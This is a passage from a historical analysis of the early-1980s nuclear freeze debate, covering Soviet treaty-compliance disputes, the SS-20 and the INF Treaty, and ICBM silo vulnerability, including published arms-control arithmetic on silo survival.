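The complaints about SALT in the early 1980s were much less clear than those about Versailles. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and McClure accused the Soviet Union of testing two. Under the treaty's rules, differences in size and weight did not count as a violation until the twelfth test, and Biden pointed out that the Soviet Union had conducted only three. Wallop thought this was absurd, since one of the missiles could carry over three times as much as any similar Soviet missile, and nine more tests would not change that. McClure and Biden also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit on missiles with multiple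 warheads and bombers with cruise missiles. The answer depended on whether a particular bomber was counted.

These cases are good evidence that the Soviet Union would have exploited every ambiguity in a freeze, but they do little to show that it would have broken one. They also suggest that the United States might have struggled to respond even with excellent intelligence.

Reagan eventually responded to the pattern as a whole on 27 May 1986, when he decided to end American observance of the SALT limits. In the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* he gave continuing Soviet noncompliance as his main reason and said that the United States would not accept a "double standard". This was a fairly weak penalty. One of the two agreements had expired, and the other was unratified and would have expired by then too. A penalty also deters cheating only if a government can avoid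 it by complying, and because Reagan had opposed SALT II before he took office, a Soviet planner might well have expected him to drop it in any case.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is the clearest case because the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country and face outward, because a large radar deep inland could also help direct defensive missiles. This one was far inland. The United States took up the case in 1983 and charged that the radar broke the treaty.

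According to Koch and colleagues, when the two countries signed the treaty, an illegal radar of this sort seemed very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly detect it. The Soviet Union built one anyway, and Koch and colleagues conclude that its leaders expected an American response they could accept. If so, they thought cheating was worthwhile even though detection was almost certain. Iklé had warned about this, and it is hard to reconcile with Brown's optimism.

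The radar's purpose was less clear. Wallop had written in 1983 that the Soviet Union had five huge radars capable of directing a nationwide missile defence, and that Americans would probably never have absolute proof of their purpose without a battle. In 1987 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov took an American delegation, including three members of the House, to see the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar. Von Hippel and colleagues report that the visitors saw no hardening against nearby nuclear explosions. The visitors could also tell from the spacing of the receiver's components that its wavelength was too long for directing a missile defence. It was an early-warning radar, less dangerous than some Americans had feared, but its location was still illegal.

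Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, acknowledged that the radar violated the treaty, and the government began to tear it down. Koch and colleagues give much of the credit to the Reagan and Bush administrations, which demanded this for more than six years while American allies doubted that the violation was serious. They concede that the Soviet Union might have held out longer if Gorbachev had not come to power. Von Hippel and his co-authors give more credit to Gorbachev's policy of openness and describe Shevardnadze as one of his reformist allies. Both explanations are plausible, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

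The case supports persisting with a complaint rather than choosing early between ignoring a violation and abandoning the treaty. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty, kept up its complaint and got what it asked for. But it took about six years to get an admission, even though the radar was a huge building that could not be moved or hidden. A five-year freeze, at the short end of what Forsberg proposed, would have expired by then.

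## The Soviet lead in intermediate-range missiles in Europe

In early 1982 the Soviet Union had about 600 land-based missiles that could hit Western Europe, and the United States had nothing comparable there. NATO had decided in December 1979 to put 572 American missiles in Europe, starting at the end of 1983. Even if both sides had obeyed it perfectly, a freeze would have cancelled all the American missiles and left the Soviet ones in place. "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked," Senator Henry Jackson argued, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*.

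The objection about the Soviet lead in intermediate-range missiles in Europe was harder for freeze supporters to answer than the claim that the United States was behind overall. They could point to an American lead in strategic warheads, but they had no similar figure for Europe.

### The SS-20 and the NATO decision

The Soviet Union had aimed missiles at Western Europe since the late 1950s. The SS-4 and SS-5 were based at fixed sites, each carried a single one-megaton warhead, and they could miss by a mile or more. In 1977 the Soviet Union began replacing them with the mobile SS-20, which had a range of about 3,000 miles and carried three 150-kiloton warheads. Gellner (1982), in *U.S.-Soviet Negotiations to Limit Intermediate-Range Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the US Congress, cited reports that put the SS-20's accuracy at anywhere from 440 to 1,200 feet.

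Soviet officials said that the SS-20 had not upset the balance, because they were scrapping old missiles as they deployed it and the total explosive yield was falling. They were right about the yield. At their peak, the older missiles numbered about 700 and carried about 700 megatons. By March 1982, according to Hansard (1983), 300 of them remained alongside 300 SS-20s, which makes a total of 435 megatons. In equivalent megatons, which give more weight to small warheads, the force had also shrunk, from 700 to about 550. But the number of warheads had grown from 700 to 1,200, and the SS-20's warheads could destroy military targets with less damage to the surrounding area. Gellner thought this might make Soviet leaders more inclined to use them.

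NATO planned to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all in West Germany, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Each would carry one warhead, under American control. A Pershing II could hit targets about 1,000 miles away in roughly eight minutes. A cruise missile, flying at about 600 miles an hour, would take two and a half hours to cover its full range of 1,500 miles.

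The decision had two tracks, under which the United States would prepare the missiles while negotiating with the Soviet Union to reduce or eliminate such missiles on both sides. It would also withdraw 1,000 shorter-range nuclear warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so that the total in Europe would fall.

### Why overall parity did not reassure the allies

The freeze campaign replied that Europe's security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers, which a freeze would preserve. On this view, a Soviet leader who fired SS-20s at West Germany would have to consider retaliation from the whole American arsenal, including weapons based outside Europe.

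Many Europeans, however, saw parity as the problem. The West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt said in October 1977 that the SALT negotiations had made the American promise to defend Europe with nuclear weapons less credible, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze. While the United States was far ahead, its president could plausibly threaten to answer an attack on West Germany with missiles based in America. The threat became less believable once the Soviet Union could do equal damage in return, because carrying it out would mean risking American cities to save German ones.

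NATO's remedy was to "couple" Europe to the American arsenal. If Soviet forces invaded, NATO could fire the new missiles at Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would probably retaliate against the United States. Knowing this, Soviet leaders could not expect to confine a war to Europe. Haig said in *Address by Secretary of State Haig* that nuclear weapons in Europe would keep the Soviet Union from ever believing it could divide the United States from its allies.

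In *NATO Nuclear Forces*, a briefing for Congress updated in January 1983, Sloan (1981) therefore called it misleading to explain the new missiles as a response to the SS-20. They were mainly a symbolic, political response to the Soviet missile, and NATO did not intend them as a direct military counter.

Gellner questioned the idea of coupling, asking why a president would be more willing to fire a missile from West Germany than from the United States if either would bring retaliation on American cities. The usual European answer was that nearby, visible missiles deter better than missiles an ocean away. That may be true, but the missiles did not reassure the hundreds of thousands of Europeans who were demonstrating against them. The United States already had F-111 bombers in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union, although NATO's bombers were ageing.

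Few people expected a Soviet attack. According to Gellner, the more immediate fear was that the Soviet Union would use its advantage to "blackmail" European governments. There is some evidence of how well this would have worked, because the Soviet Union had SS-20s in the field for six years before the first American missiles arrived. During those years it probably wanted Western Europe to cancel NATO's plan to deploy the American missiles more than it wanted anything else from the region, and it tried both threats and offers. Belgium and the Netherlands hesitated, but Britain, Italy and West Germany went ahead, so the SS-20s do not seem to have given the Soviet government much power to dictate. However, the prospect of American missiles may have helped these governments resist, and a freeze would have removed that prospect.

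### Haig's six-to-one figure

On 10 March 1982, the day Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution, Haig told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union had a six-to-one advantage in Europe. Reagan had used the same ratio the previous November, and the State Department had published a table to support it. The table counted 3,825 Soviet missiles and aircraft and 560 American aircraft, a ratio of nearly seven to one.

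Miller objected that Haig's figure left out French nuclear forces and the American submarine missiles assigned to NATO. He was right, but counting the 131 French missiles and bombers and the 32 to 48 American submarine missiles lowers the ratio only to a little over five to one.

How one treats fighter-bombers matters more. They made up 2,700 of the Soviet total, and the 560 American aircraft were all types that the Soviet government also classed as fighter-bombers. The table below is based on figures Gellner collected from the two governments.

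| What is counted | Soviet | Western | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s against comparable US missiles | 600 | 0 | none |
| State Department count of missiles and aircraft | 3,825 | 560 | 6.8 to 1 |
| Adding US submarine missiles assigned to NATO | 3,825 | 592–608 | 6.3–6.5 to 1 |
| Adding British and French forces as well | 3,825 | 845–861 | 4.4–4.5 to 1 |
| All of these, without fighter-bombers on either side | 1,125 | 285–301 | 3.7–3.9 to 1 |
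| All of these, without Soviet fighter-bombers only | 1,125 | 845–861 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Soviet government count | 975 | 986 | 1.0 to 1 |

With British and French forces included, the Soviet Union led by about four to one, whether fighter-bombers were counted on both sides or on neither. The Soviet government arrived at a balance by counting American fighter-bombers but not its own, the only one of these methods that nearly eliminated the lead. Time also faulted the Soviet count for giving Britain's old Vulcan bombers the same weight as the modern Soviet Backfire, and for including West German Pershing I missiles that had no warheads of their own.

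The State Department wasn't even-handed either. It seems to have counted every nuclear-capable Soviet fighter-bomber of certain models, while leaving out some American F-4s and all the F-16s. Many of these aircraft on both sides would have carried conventional bombs in a war. It also included the Soviet SS-12 missile, whose range of about 500 miles was below the department's stated minimum of 600.

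Haig exaggerated the Soviet lead, but other Western counts also found a substantial one. In May 1983 the British government put the numbers at about 4,000 for the Warsaw Pact and under 1,000 for NATO (Hansard 1983). Sloan quoted the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which included the submarine missiles and the British and French forces and still found the balance "distinctly unfavorable to NATO".

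But NATO's plan would not have closed the gap. On the State Department's figures, another 572 American missiles would have cut the ratio only from 6.8:1 to 3.4:1. That fits Sloan's view that the missiles were meant to link Europe to the American arsenal, and it makes the six-to-one figure a poor argument for deploying them.

### Brezhnev's moratorium

Miller's better point was that an early freeze would restrict the Soviet Union first. The Soviet force grew from about 300 SS-20s in March 1982 to an estimated 340 by January 1983. A freeze in March 1982 would have prevented about 40 new launchers, with 120 warheads, in those ten months without stopping any NATO deployments. From December 1983 it would have stopped NATO from deploying its own missiles too. Miller's point therefore supports a freeze that could be negotiated within a year or so. It is a weak argument for one that took several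 years to negotiate, as many arms controllers expected.

On 16 March 1982, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop deploying medium-range missiles in its European territory until the two sides reached an agreement, or until the United States made "practical preparations" to deploy its missiles. In 1979 he had offered to stop at 120 SS-20s, fewer than half the number deployed by 1982, if NATO turned down the American missiles.

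The White House replied the same day that the offer was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium", in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1982). The offer depended on NATO's not going ahead, and it allowed the Soviet Union to keep deploying SS-20s east of the Ural Mountains, from where they could still hit Western Europe.

The two governments also disagreed about Soviet deployments. Earlier that month, according to *SS20 spread ‘halted’*, a Soviet spokesman said the Soviet Union had deployed no SS-20s in Europe since November, while Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, said it was deploying one every five days. Both statements could have been true if the new missiles were going to Asia.

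On 30 June Richard Burt of the State Department charged that the Soviet Union was still building bases it had begun before the announcement and had finished two in the west of the country, but he acknowledged that it had started no new ones. The Soviet news agency TASS replied that Burt knew he was lying. The dispute was at least partly about what a halt to deployment meant, because Brezhnev had not said whether it allowed work on half-built bases to continue.

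The moratorium does seem to have had some effect. The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* later said that a 1982 moratorium on new SS-20 construction in the western Soviet Union had apparently allowed the Soviet Union to deploy faster in the Far East. *Soviets open new base for SS2O missile* reported that by February 1983 American intelligence had identified a twelfth base in Siberia, bringing the number of SS-20s within range of much of Asia to 108.

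Gellner reported that about 100 SS-20s in western Siberia could already be aimed at either Europe or China, which is good evidence against regional freezes on mobile missiles. Forsberg's freeze would have avoided this problem because it applied everywhere, but its text would still have had to specify what happened to unfinished bases.

### The walkout and the treaty

Reagan had made his own offer, the "zero option", in November 1981. The United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. The month before, Weinberger had told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union would certainly reject the offer and that the United States would look like the "White Hats". Gellner noted that many officials in NATO countries doubted that the Soviet Union would trade over 600 existing missiles for 572 that did not exist yet.

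Paul Warnke, the former SALT negotiator who supported the freeze, was more hopeful. He favoured the zero option and thought an agreement close to it was possible because the Soviet Union was very afraid of the new American missiles. This fit awkwardly with his support for a freeze, which would have cancelled the missiles and removed that fear. Eugene Rostow, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress in February 1982 that the Soviet Union would have no incentive to negotiate seriously unless there was a clear determination to deploy the missiles.

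The Soviet Union proposed that each side reduce to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft by 1990, with British and French forces counted on the Western side. The Soviet government put those forces at 253, which would have left the United States with 47 missiles and aircraft, while the Soviet Union could have kept 300 SS-20s.

In the summer of 1982 Nitze, now the chief American negotiator, took his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, for a walk in the woods outside Geneva. He suggested that the United States give up the Pershing II and limit its cruise missiles in return for sharp cuts in SS-20s. Neither this proposal nor an American offer of equal numbers in March 1983 led to an agreement. In November 1983 the first American missiles arrived in Europe and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

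The CIA (1983) had warned in February that if NATO deployed, the Soviet Union would probably end its moratorium and add SS-20s in Europe. A later American intelligence estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, described the building of bases for SS-20s and new mobile ICBMs as the most notable trend in Soviet offensive forces during 1984. For the first year or so, deployment looked like a failure because both sides had more missiles and were not negotiating.

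The two governments resumed talks in 1985, the year Gorbachev came to power. That autumn he offered a first stage in which the United States would keep 100 cruise missiles in Europe and the Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s to the combined total of British and French systems, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet side insisted that any agreement on these missiles come with limits on strategic forces and on Reagan's missile-defence programme, as *Reykjavik and European Security* recounts.

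In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition. The Soviet Union also stopped asking for compensation for British and French forces in these talks, according to Schroeder's *Arms Control and British and French Nuclear Forces* (1987). In December Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated the whole class of missiles on both sides and provided for inspections to verify this.

Some of the allies were unhappy. In the spring of 1987, the West German government held out for a couple of weeks against including shorter-range missiles because it felt this would leave the country uniquely exposed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense*. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher recalled that she had always disliked the zero option and had gone along with it hoping the Soviet Union would never accept it.

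Their reluctance suggests that the SS-20 was not their main worry and that they valued the American missiles for their own sake, as Sloan had said. The treaty left them without American missiles on their soil, as a freeze would have. But it also removed the SS-20s, which a freeze alone would have left in place, so it answered Jackson's complaint.

### Explanations of the treaty

George Bush gave the best-known explanation in 1992: "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." In his view, peace through strength had worked. The sequence of Soviet offers gives this view some support. Before NATO deployed, the Soviet Union wanted an agreement that left almost no room for American missiles. Two years after deployment began, Gorbachev was willing to let 100 of them stay, at least for a time. He eventually accepted the terms Reagan had proposed in 1981, and in return the Pershing II was removed.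 Soviet observers had feared that missile would destroy their command centres before they could respond.

More than three years passed between the first deployments and Gorbachev's decision, which weakens this explanation. The missiles alone did not bring Soviet leaders to accept zero in 1984, 1985 or 1986. Gorbachev and two senior colleagues, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, later denied that American military strength had intimidated them, though they would have been reluctant to admit it if it had.

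The historian Lawrence Wittner, writing in Boston Review, gave most of the credit to public pressure. He interviewed Reagan-era officials, including Thomas Graham, a senior arms-control official, who said the administration had proposed the zero option to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed" and that deployment went ahead. Others denied this, but all of them connected the proposal with the protests. On the night of the announcement, Burt told a leader of the European peace movement, with a chuckle, "we got the idea from your banners." Reagan wrote that the proposal came out of the "realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe".

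According to Chernyaev's notes of a Politburo meeting in late February 1987, which Wittner also cites, Gorbachev told his colleagues that separating the missiles from the other issues would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". George Shultz, Haig's successor as secretary of state, thought it would have been "political dynamite" for the United States to abandon the zero option at that point.

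This is good evidence that protest shaped the American offer and made it hard to withdraw, but weaker evidence about Soviet motives. The line in Chernyaev's notes shows how Gorbachev presented the decision to the Politburo, and he may have had other reasons, including the Pershing II. Public opinion was also hostile to the missiles in 1983, yet the Soviet Union walked out of the talks that year. Wittner was arguing against those who credited the military build-up, and he gave much less attention to what the deployed missiles contributed.

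Gorbachev's decisions explain the timing best. The American missiles had been in Europe since 1983 and the protests had begun even earlier, but the Soviet position changed decisively only when he gave up the conditions that had blocked a treaty. The protests and the missiles explain what he was able to agree to. The United States might never have proposed that neither side have any intermediate-range missiles without the protests, and it would have had much less to trade if it hadn't deployed its own.

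None of this shows what would have happened under a freeze. Gorbachev might have cut the SS-20s anyway, perhaps in exchange for something else. He did not always insist on an equal trade, since he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 while the United States continued its own. But he kept the SS-20s for two years while he bargained over them, and he might have kept them longer if the United States had had no missiles in Europe to give up. If he had not come to power, the SS-20s might have remained for many years after a freeze, but his predecessors had not given them up in response to NATO's missiles either.

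## Missile silo vulnerability and the ban on modernisation

Critics of the freeze made two separate objections about long-range forces. The Reagan administration said the United States was behind and that a freeze would keep it there. Many arms controllers thought the forces were roughly equal, but objected that a freeze would preserve missiles that an enemy could destroy in their silos, and would forbid safer replacements. Showing that the forces were equal answers only the first objection.

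### Which side was ahead

Feiveson and von Hippel, in *The freeze and the counterforce race*, counted 9,378 American strategic warheads in 1982 and 8,029 Soviet ones. The table combines their warhead figures with launcher counts from the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), better known as the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, Brent Scowcroft. Reagan asked the commission in January 1983 to work out what to do about land-based missiles.

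| Measure | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| All strategic warheads | 9,378 | 8,029 |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 2,152 | 5,158 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | 4,656 | 2,558 |
| Warheads on bombers | 2,570 | 313 |
| Area all the warheads could flatten, thousand square kilometres | 965 | 1,670 |
| ICBM launchers | 1,047 | nearly 1,400 |
| Missile submarines | 34 | 62 |
| Strategic bombers | about 330 | about 150 |

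Lowenthal and Freedman also judged that the United States led in ICBM accuracy, and the commission thought American submarines were quieter and the United States was better at hunting Soviet ones. The Soviet Union led in throw-weight and total explosive power. Its missiles were also newer, which would matter if a freeze lasted long enough for missiles to wear out.

The Soviet lead in destructive power was 1.7 to 1, measured by the areas in the table. Barlow, writing for the Heritage Foundation, had estimated it at 4 to 1 using equivalent megatons. Applying his formula to Feiveson and von Hippel's figures gives about 2,100 equivalent megatons for American missiles alone, which is almost exactly his figure for the whole American force. He seems to have left out the bombers, which would add about 1,800.

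Parity is a fair description of these figures. Most of the Soviet Union's leads came from its large land-based missiles. The administration's best argument was that these missiles were the weapons most able to destroy the other side's silos. Its claim that the United States was behind therefore depended mostly on whether the Soviet Union could destroy the American silos and what it would gain by doing so.

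### How many silos would survive an attack

In 1979 the Pentagon released a graph of how many American silos would survive a Soviet attack, but deleted the numbers from the vertical axis. Feiveson and von Hippel worked out the missing numbers from published estimates of the 1978 Soviet force.

Their calculation starts with the yield of the attacking warhead, which is its explosive energy in megatons of TNT, and the hardness of the silo, which is the blast pressure it can withstand. These give the lethal radius, R, within which an explosion destroys the silo:

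R ≈ 460 × (Y / H)^(1/3) metres

Here Y is the yield in megatons and H is the hardness in thousands of pounds per square inch. American silos could withstand about 2,000 pounds per square inch, and American analysts put the main Soviet warheads at 500 to 750 kilotons. These figures give a lethal radius of roughly 300 to 340 metres.

Analysts measure accuracy by the median miss distance, or circular error probable (CEP), which is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead works, its chance of landing inside the lethal radius is

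P = 1 − e^(−0.7 × (R / CEP)²)

Suppose the lethal radius is 320 metres, the median miss distance is 370 metres, each warhead has a 90 percent chance of working, and the Soviet Union fires two warheads at each of the 1,052 silos the United States had in 1982.

- (320 / 370)² is 0.75, so a working warhead has a 1 − e^(−0.52), or 41 percent, chance of destroying the silo.
- Allowing for failures, each warhead has a 0.9 × 0.41, or 37 percent, chance.
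- A silo has a 63 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 0.63 × 0.63, or 40 percent, chance of surviving two.
- About 420 of the 1,052 silos survive.

Feiveson and von Hippel's own range, using higher and lower values for each quantity, was 225 to 640. They assumed the Soviet Union would aim two warheads at each silo, because American silos held about two warheads on average and a heavier attack would use up the Soviet force faster than the American one. The formula does not account for the possibility that the first explosion would wreck the second warhead.

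The result depends heavily on accuracy. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the miss distance does as much for an attacker as an eightfold increase in yield. Only the miss distance varies in the table.

| Median miss distance | Silos surviving, out of 1,052 |
|---|---|
| 220 metres | 100 |
| 280 metres | 220 |
| 370 metres | 420 |
| 430 metres | 530 |
| 700 metres | 810 |

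American officials believed the true figures were near the top of the table. A 1981 Pentagon booklet, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power*, gave a single warhead from the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, a better than even chance of destroying a silo. Robert Dean, a State Department official who defended the administration's policy at the Federation of American Scientists hearings in September 1982, said that a Soviet strike could destroy 90 to 98 percent of American ICBMs.

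Soviet records now show that these estimates were too high. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. US intelligence had estimated miss distances of 220 to 280 metres for the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began deploying in 1979, but the figure in Soviet flight tests was 350 to 430 metres. The missiles' warheads were also only 400 to 500 kilotons. With these numbers, the formula leaves about 450 to 650 silos standing. The test flights were shorter than the distance to the American silos, so the missiles might have been even less accurate in a war. Podvig concludes that in 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that US intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier.

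This is strong evidence, because Soviet officials compiled the figures for their own use and had no reason to understate them. Nobody in the American debate had them in 1982, so it was reasonable for American officials to worry. But the records also weaken the claim that a freeze would have left American silos in danger. The Soviet Union later built two missiles with a miss distance of about 220 metres, but it did not decide to develop them until 1983 and deployed them from 1987–88. One of them, a new version of the SS-18, carried 800-kiloton warheads. Two of these warheads for every American silo would have left only about 80 silos intact. A freeze that took effect in 1983 and worked would have stopped both missiles.

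### What the Soviet Union would gain

Feiveson and von Hippel then considered a successful attack. They assumed that only 20 percent of the silos survived and that the attack came during a crisis, with three-quarters of US missile submarines at sea and three-quarters of US bombers ready to take off. They counted all other submarines and bombers as lost. These assumptions, applied to their warhead counts, give the following results:

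| American warheads | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 2,152 | 430 |
| Submarine missiles | 4,656 | 3,490 |
| Bombers | 2,570 | 1,930 |
| Total | 9,378 | 5,850 |

The Soviet Union would have used about 2,100 warheads to destroy about 1,700 American warheads in their silos. The United States would still have had about 2,000 equivalent megatons, or more than 1,000 if the attack had come without warning. In 1968 the Pentagon had estimated that 200 equivalent megatons would destroy 72 percent of Soviet industry.

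The Scowcroft Commission added that the Soviet Union would have trouble destroying both the silos and the bombers in one attack. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast would reach the bomber bases well before ICBMs from the Soviet Union could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union fired everything at once, the president would have more than a quarter of an hour after the nuclear explosions on the bomber bases to launch the American ICBMs. If it held back the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, the bombers would take off when American sensors detected the ICBM launches.

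People who worried about a "window of vulnerability" replied, as Lowenthal and Freedman explained, that the surviving submarine missiles and bombers would not be accurate enough to attack hardened military targets. A president could attack only Soviet cities, and he might do nothing because the Soviet Union would then destroy American ones. Soviet leaders who foresaw this might take more risks in a crisis, even if they never fired a missile.

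But this assumes that a president could regard the first strike as limited. Dean told the hearings that an earlier official estimate had put American deaths as low as 800,000. Von Hippel, who was on the panel questioning him, replied that reviewers had got the estimate raised to between 2 and 20 million, and that later figures were higher still. His article with Feiveson gave a recent government range of 24 to 45 million for an attack that also hit bomber and submarine bases. Dean said that the death toll did not determine what the United States had to do to deny the Soviet Union the option of striking first. That is true, but a government that expected thousands of warheads in return would already have a strong reason not to attack.

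Paul Nitze, the arms negotiator, argued that even thousands of surviving megatons might not be enough. In 1979 he gave the Senate a calculation that assumed the Soviet Union had evacuated about 80 percent of its urban and industrial population, spread them evenly over a million square miles, and put them in good fallout shelters for two weeks. American weapons could then cover at most 3.5 percent of that area with fallout heavy enough to kill them. Feiveson and von Hippel pointed out that he did not explain how these people would live afterwards with the Soviet economy destroyed. An evacuation on that scale would also take days and be impossible to hide, so the United States could put more of its submarines to sea and its bombers on alert.

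### MX, Trident II and launch on warning

The administration wanted three new missiles that could destroy Soviet silos or command posts: the MX, a large ICBM with ten warheads; the Trident II, a submarine missile; and the Pershing II, a fast missile to be based in West Germany. Feiveson and von Hippel counted more than 10,000 new silo-destroying warheads in the whole American programme. That total overstates the danger of a surprise attack, because several thousand of the warheads were on cruise missiles, which take hours to arrive. But 100 MX missiles and a fleet armed with Trident IIs could have put two fast, accurate warheads on each of the Soviet Union's 1,400 silos.

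The Soviet Union had more to lose from such an attack. About 64 percent of its strategic warheads were in silos, compared with 23 percent of American ones. It normally kept only 15 percent of its missile submarines at sea and no bombers on alert. American analysts estimated that its silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but Podvig found that none could withstand more than 1,500 and that about 40 percent could withstand 150 at most.

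Feiveson and von Hippel feared that the new American missiles would push Soviet leaders to adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before anything has exploded. The Carter administration had acknowledged this danger in a 1980 report to Congress on its own weapons programmes. In July 1982 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, wrote that modern detection systems and the readiness of Soviet forces would prevent the United States from dealing a crippling blow. Feiveson and von Hippel took this as a hint that his government was considering launch on warning.

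Von Hippel pressed Dean on this at the hearings, asking why the United States needed accurate warheads to attack Soviet silos after a Soviet first strike, when the Soviet Union would surely be ready by then to launch its remaining missiles on warning. Dean said he wasn't sure he understood the question. He said the main purpose of the MX and the Trident II was to be harder to destroy than existing missiles, and that it was unfair to call them "silo-killing systems as such", although he said both would be very accurate and would probably force the Soviet Union to do something about its silos.

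When von Hippel said that the main difference between Trident I and Trident II was Trident II's ability to destroy silos, Dean answered that the newer missile also had a longer range. A longer range gives a submarine more ocean to hide in. But the admiral in charge of the Navy's nuclear warfare division had told the Senate in 1981 that the Navy was not advocating Trident II for its range, because Trident I already had "a very comfortable range". The Scowcroft Commission did think the extra range would make submarines safer, so Dean's answer had some basis, but range was still a weak reason to build a new missile.

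The physicist Richard Garwin made von Hippel's point more bluntly. If the United States fired at Soviet silos, he said, the Soviet Union would launch its missiles while the attack was on its way, and "we would destroy empty silos." He said nobody in government had ever officially addressed a proposal to make existing Trident I missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, which he took as proof that officials did not really care about matching Soviet counterforce. He thought any reasonable freeze would reduce the pressure to launch under attack, and he did not want Soviet leaders to have only ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

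The best argument for the new missiles was that some Soviet leaders might fear losing their command bunkers, missiles and means of control more than the destruction of cities. The commission took this view and thought it would be "extremely unstable over the long run" if only the Soviet Union could destroy such targets, because Soviet leaders might think they could get away with a conventional or limited nuclear attack. The point about empty silos is not a full answer to this argument, which is about threatening to use nuclear weapons first to defend allies, and bunkers, unlike missiles, stay where they are. But the weapons that made this threat credible also gave the Soviet Union a reason to fire early.

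The Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate during or after an attack without the MX to prompt it. Podvig describes work for this purpose on an automated command system from the late 1960s and on a network of early-warning radars and satellites from the early 1970s. A freeze in 1983 would not have undone this work, but it would have kept Soviet leaders from having to rely more on these systems.

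The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that nearly all the former Soviet officials in one set of interviews said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. One reason was that satellite photographs showed that American silos were poorly protected and close together. The officials inferred that missiles so unlikely to survive an attack were meant to be used first. They were speaking after the Cold War and may have wanted to justify the Soviet build-up, but many Americans drew the same inference from Soviet silos.

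### Replacing vulnerable missiles

The vulnerability of missile silos gave arms controllers who accepted parity their strongest argument against a freeze. If silos full of warheads tempt an attacker, a freeze would preserve that temptation. According to the National Academies, these critics complained that a freeze would bar a new American land-based missile that could survive an attack, while leaving in place the large Soviet missiles that made it necessary.

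The number of warheads in each silo matters as much as the number of silos. Suppose two attacking warheads have an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. On average, they destroy 2.4 warheads if the silo holds a Minuteman III with three, eight if it holds an MX with ten, and only 0.8 if it holds a missile with one. In the last case, the attacker uses more warheads than it destroys.

This is why the Scowcroft Commission recommended a new single-warhead missile in April 1983. It would weigh about 15 tons, against nearly 100 for the MX, so a vehicle could move it around to make it hard for an attacker to find. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles* reported that the commission wanted full-scale development to begin by 1987. The commission also wanted research on smaller submarines, because a fleet of large ones, each with about 200 warheads, would give the Soviet Union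 a few very valuable targets.

The commission's findings on vulnerability helped the freeze campaign more than the administration. The commission still believed that the Soviet Union could destroy almost all the American silos, but it said that judging the silos separately from submarines and bombers had led the country to look for a perfect missile that did not exist. It did not think the problem needed an immediate solution.

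The commission then recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. By the arithmetic above, 200 Soviet warheads could destroy about 800 of the 1,000 warheads these missiles would carry. The commission argued that the MX would remove the Soviet advantage in ICBMs, help deter an attack on American allies, and encourage the Soviet Union to negotiate. But it said that the silos might not remain reasonably safe beyond the end of the century.

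The commission also had to take account of growing support for arms control, and Reagan needed at least 30 members of the House to change their votes on the MX, according to an article in the New Leader, now on the Belfer Center's website. The commission insisted that the MX, the small missile and a new approach to arms control belonged together. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Reagan endorsed the whole package on 19 April.

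The United States carried out only part of the package. It eventually deployed 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, but cancelled the small missile in 1992 without deploying any. A freeze would have blocked both missiles. Since the United States never deployed the small missile, which was the safer of the two, the practical effect would have been to stop the MX, which made the silo problem worse. The critics were right that modernisation could make both sides safer, but a government that is free to modernise doesn't necessarily choose the safer weapons.

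The Soviet Union built the kind of missile the commission had in mind, a single-warhead ICBM on a truck called the Topol. It first tested the Topol in flight in 1983, began deploying it in 1985 and, according to Podvig, had 288 by 1990. A freeze would probably have stopped the Topol and left Soviet leaders dependent on silos that were weaker than the Americans knew. This is the best historical support for the critics' objection, although few of them worried about the safety of Soviet missiles. But mobile missiles are harder to count, and Feiveson and von Hippel had warned that this would make them harder to eliminate by agreement.

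Other agreements could have steered modernisation without banning it. In a September 1983 letter to Scowcroft (Reagan Library, 1983), supporters of a "build-down" proposed that each country destroy three old warheads for every new one it put on a multiple-warhead ICBM, with easier terms for small single-warhead missiles. The build-down was better designed than a freeze to solve the silo problem. Forsberg's freeze had no such rule. It would have let a navy replace submarines one for one, but not replace one large submarine with several small ones.

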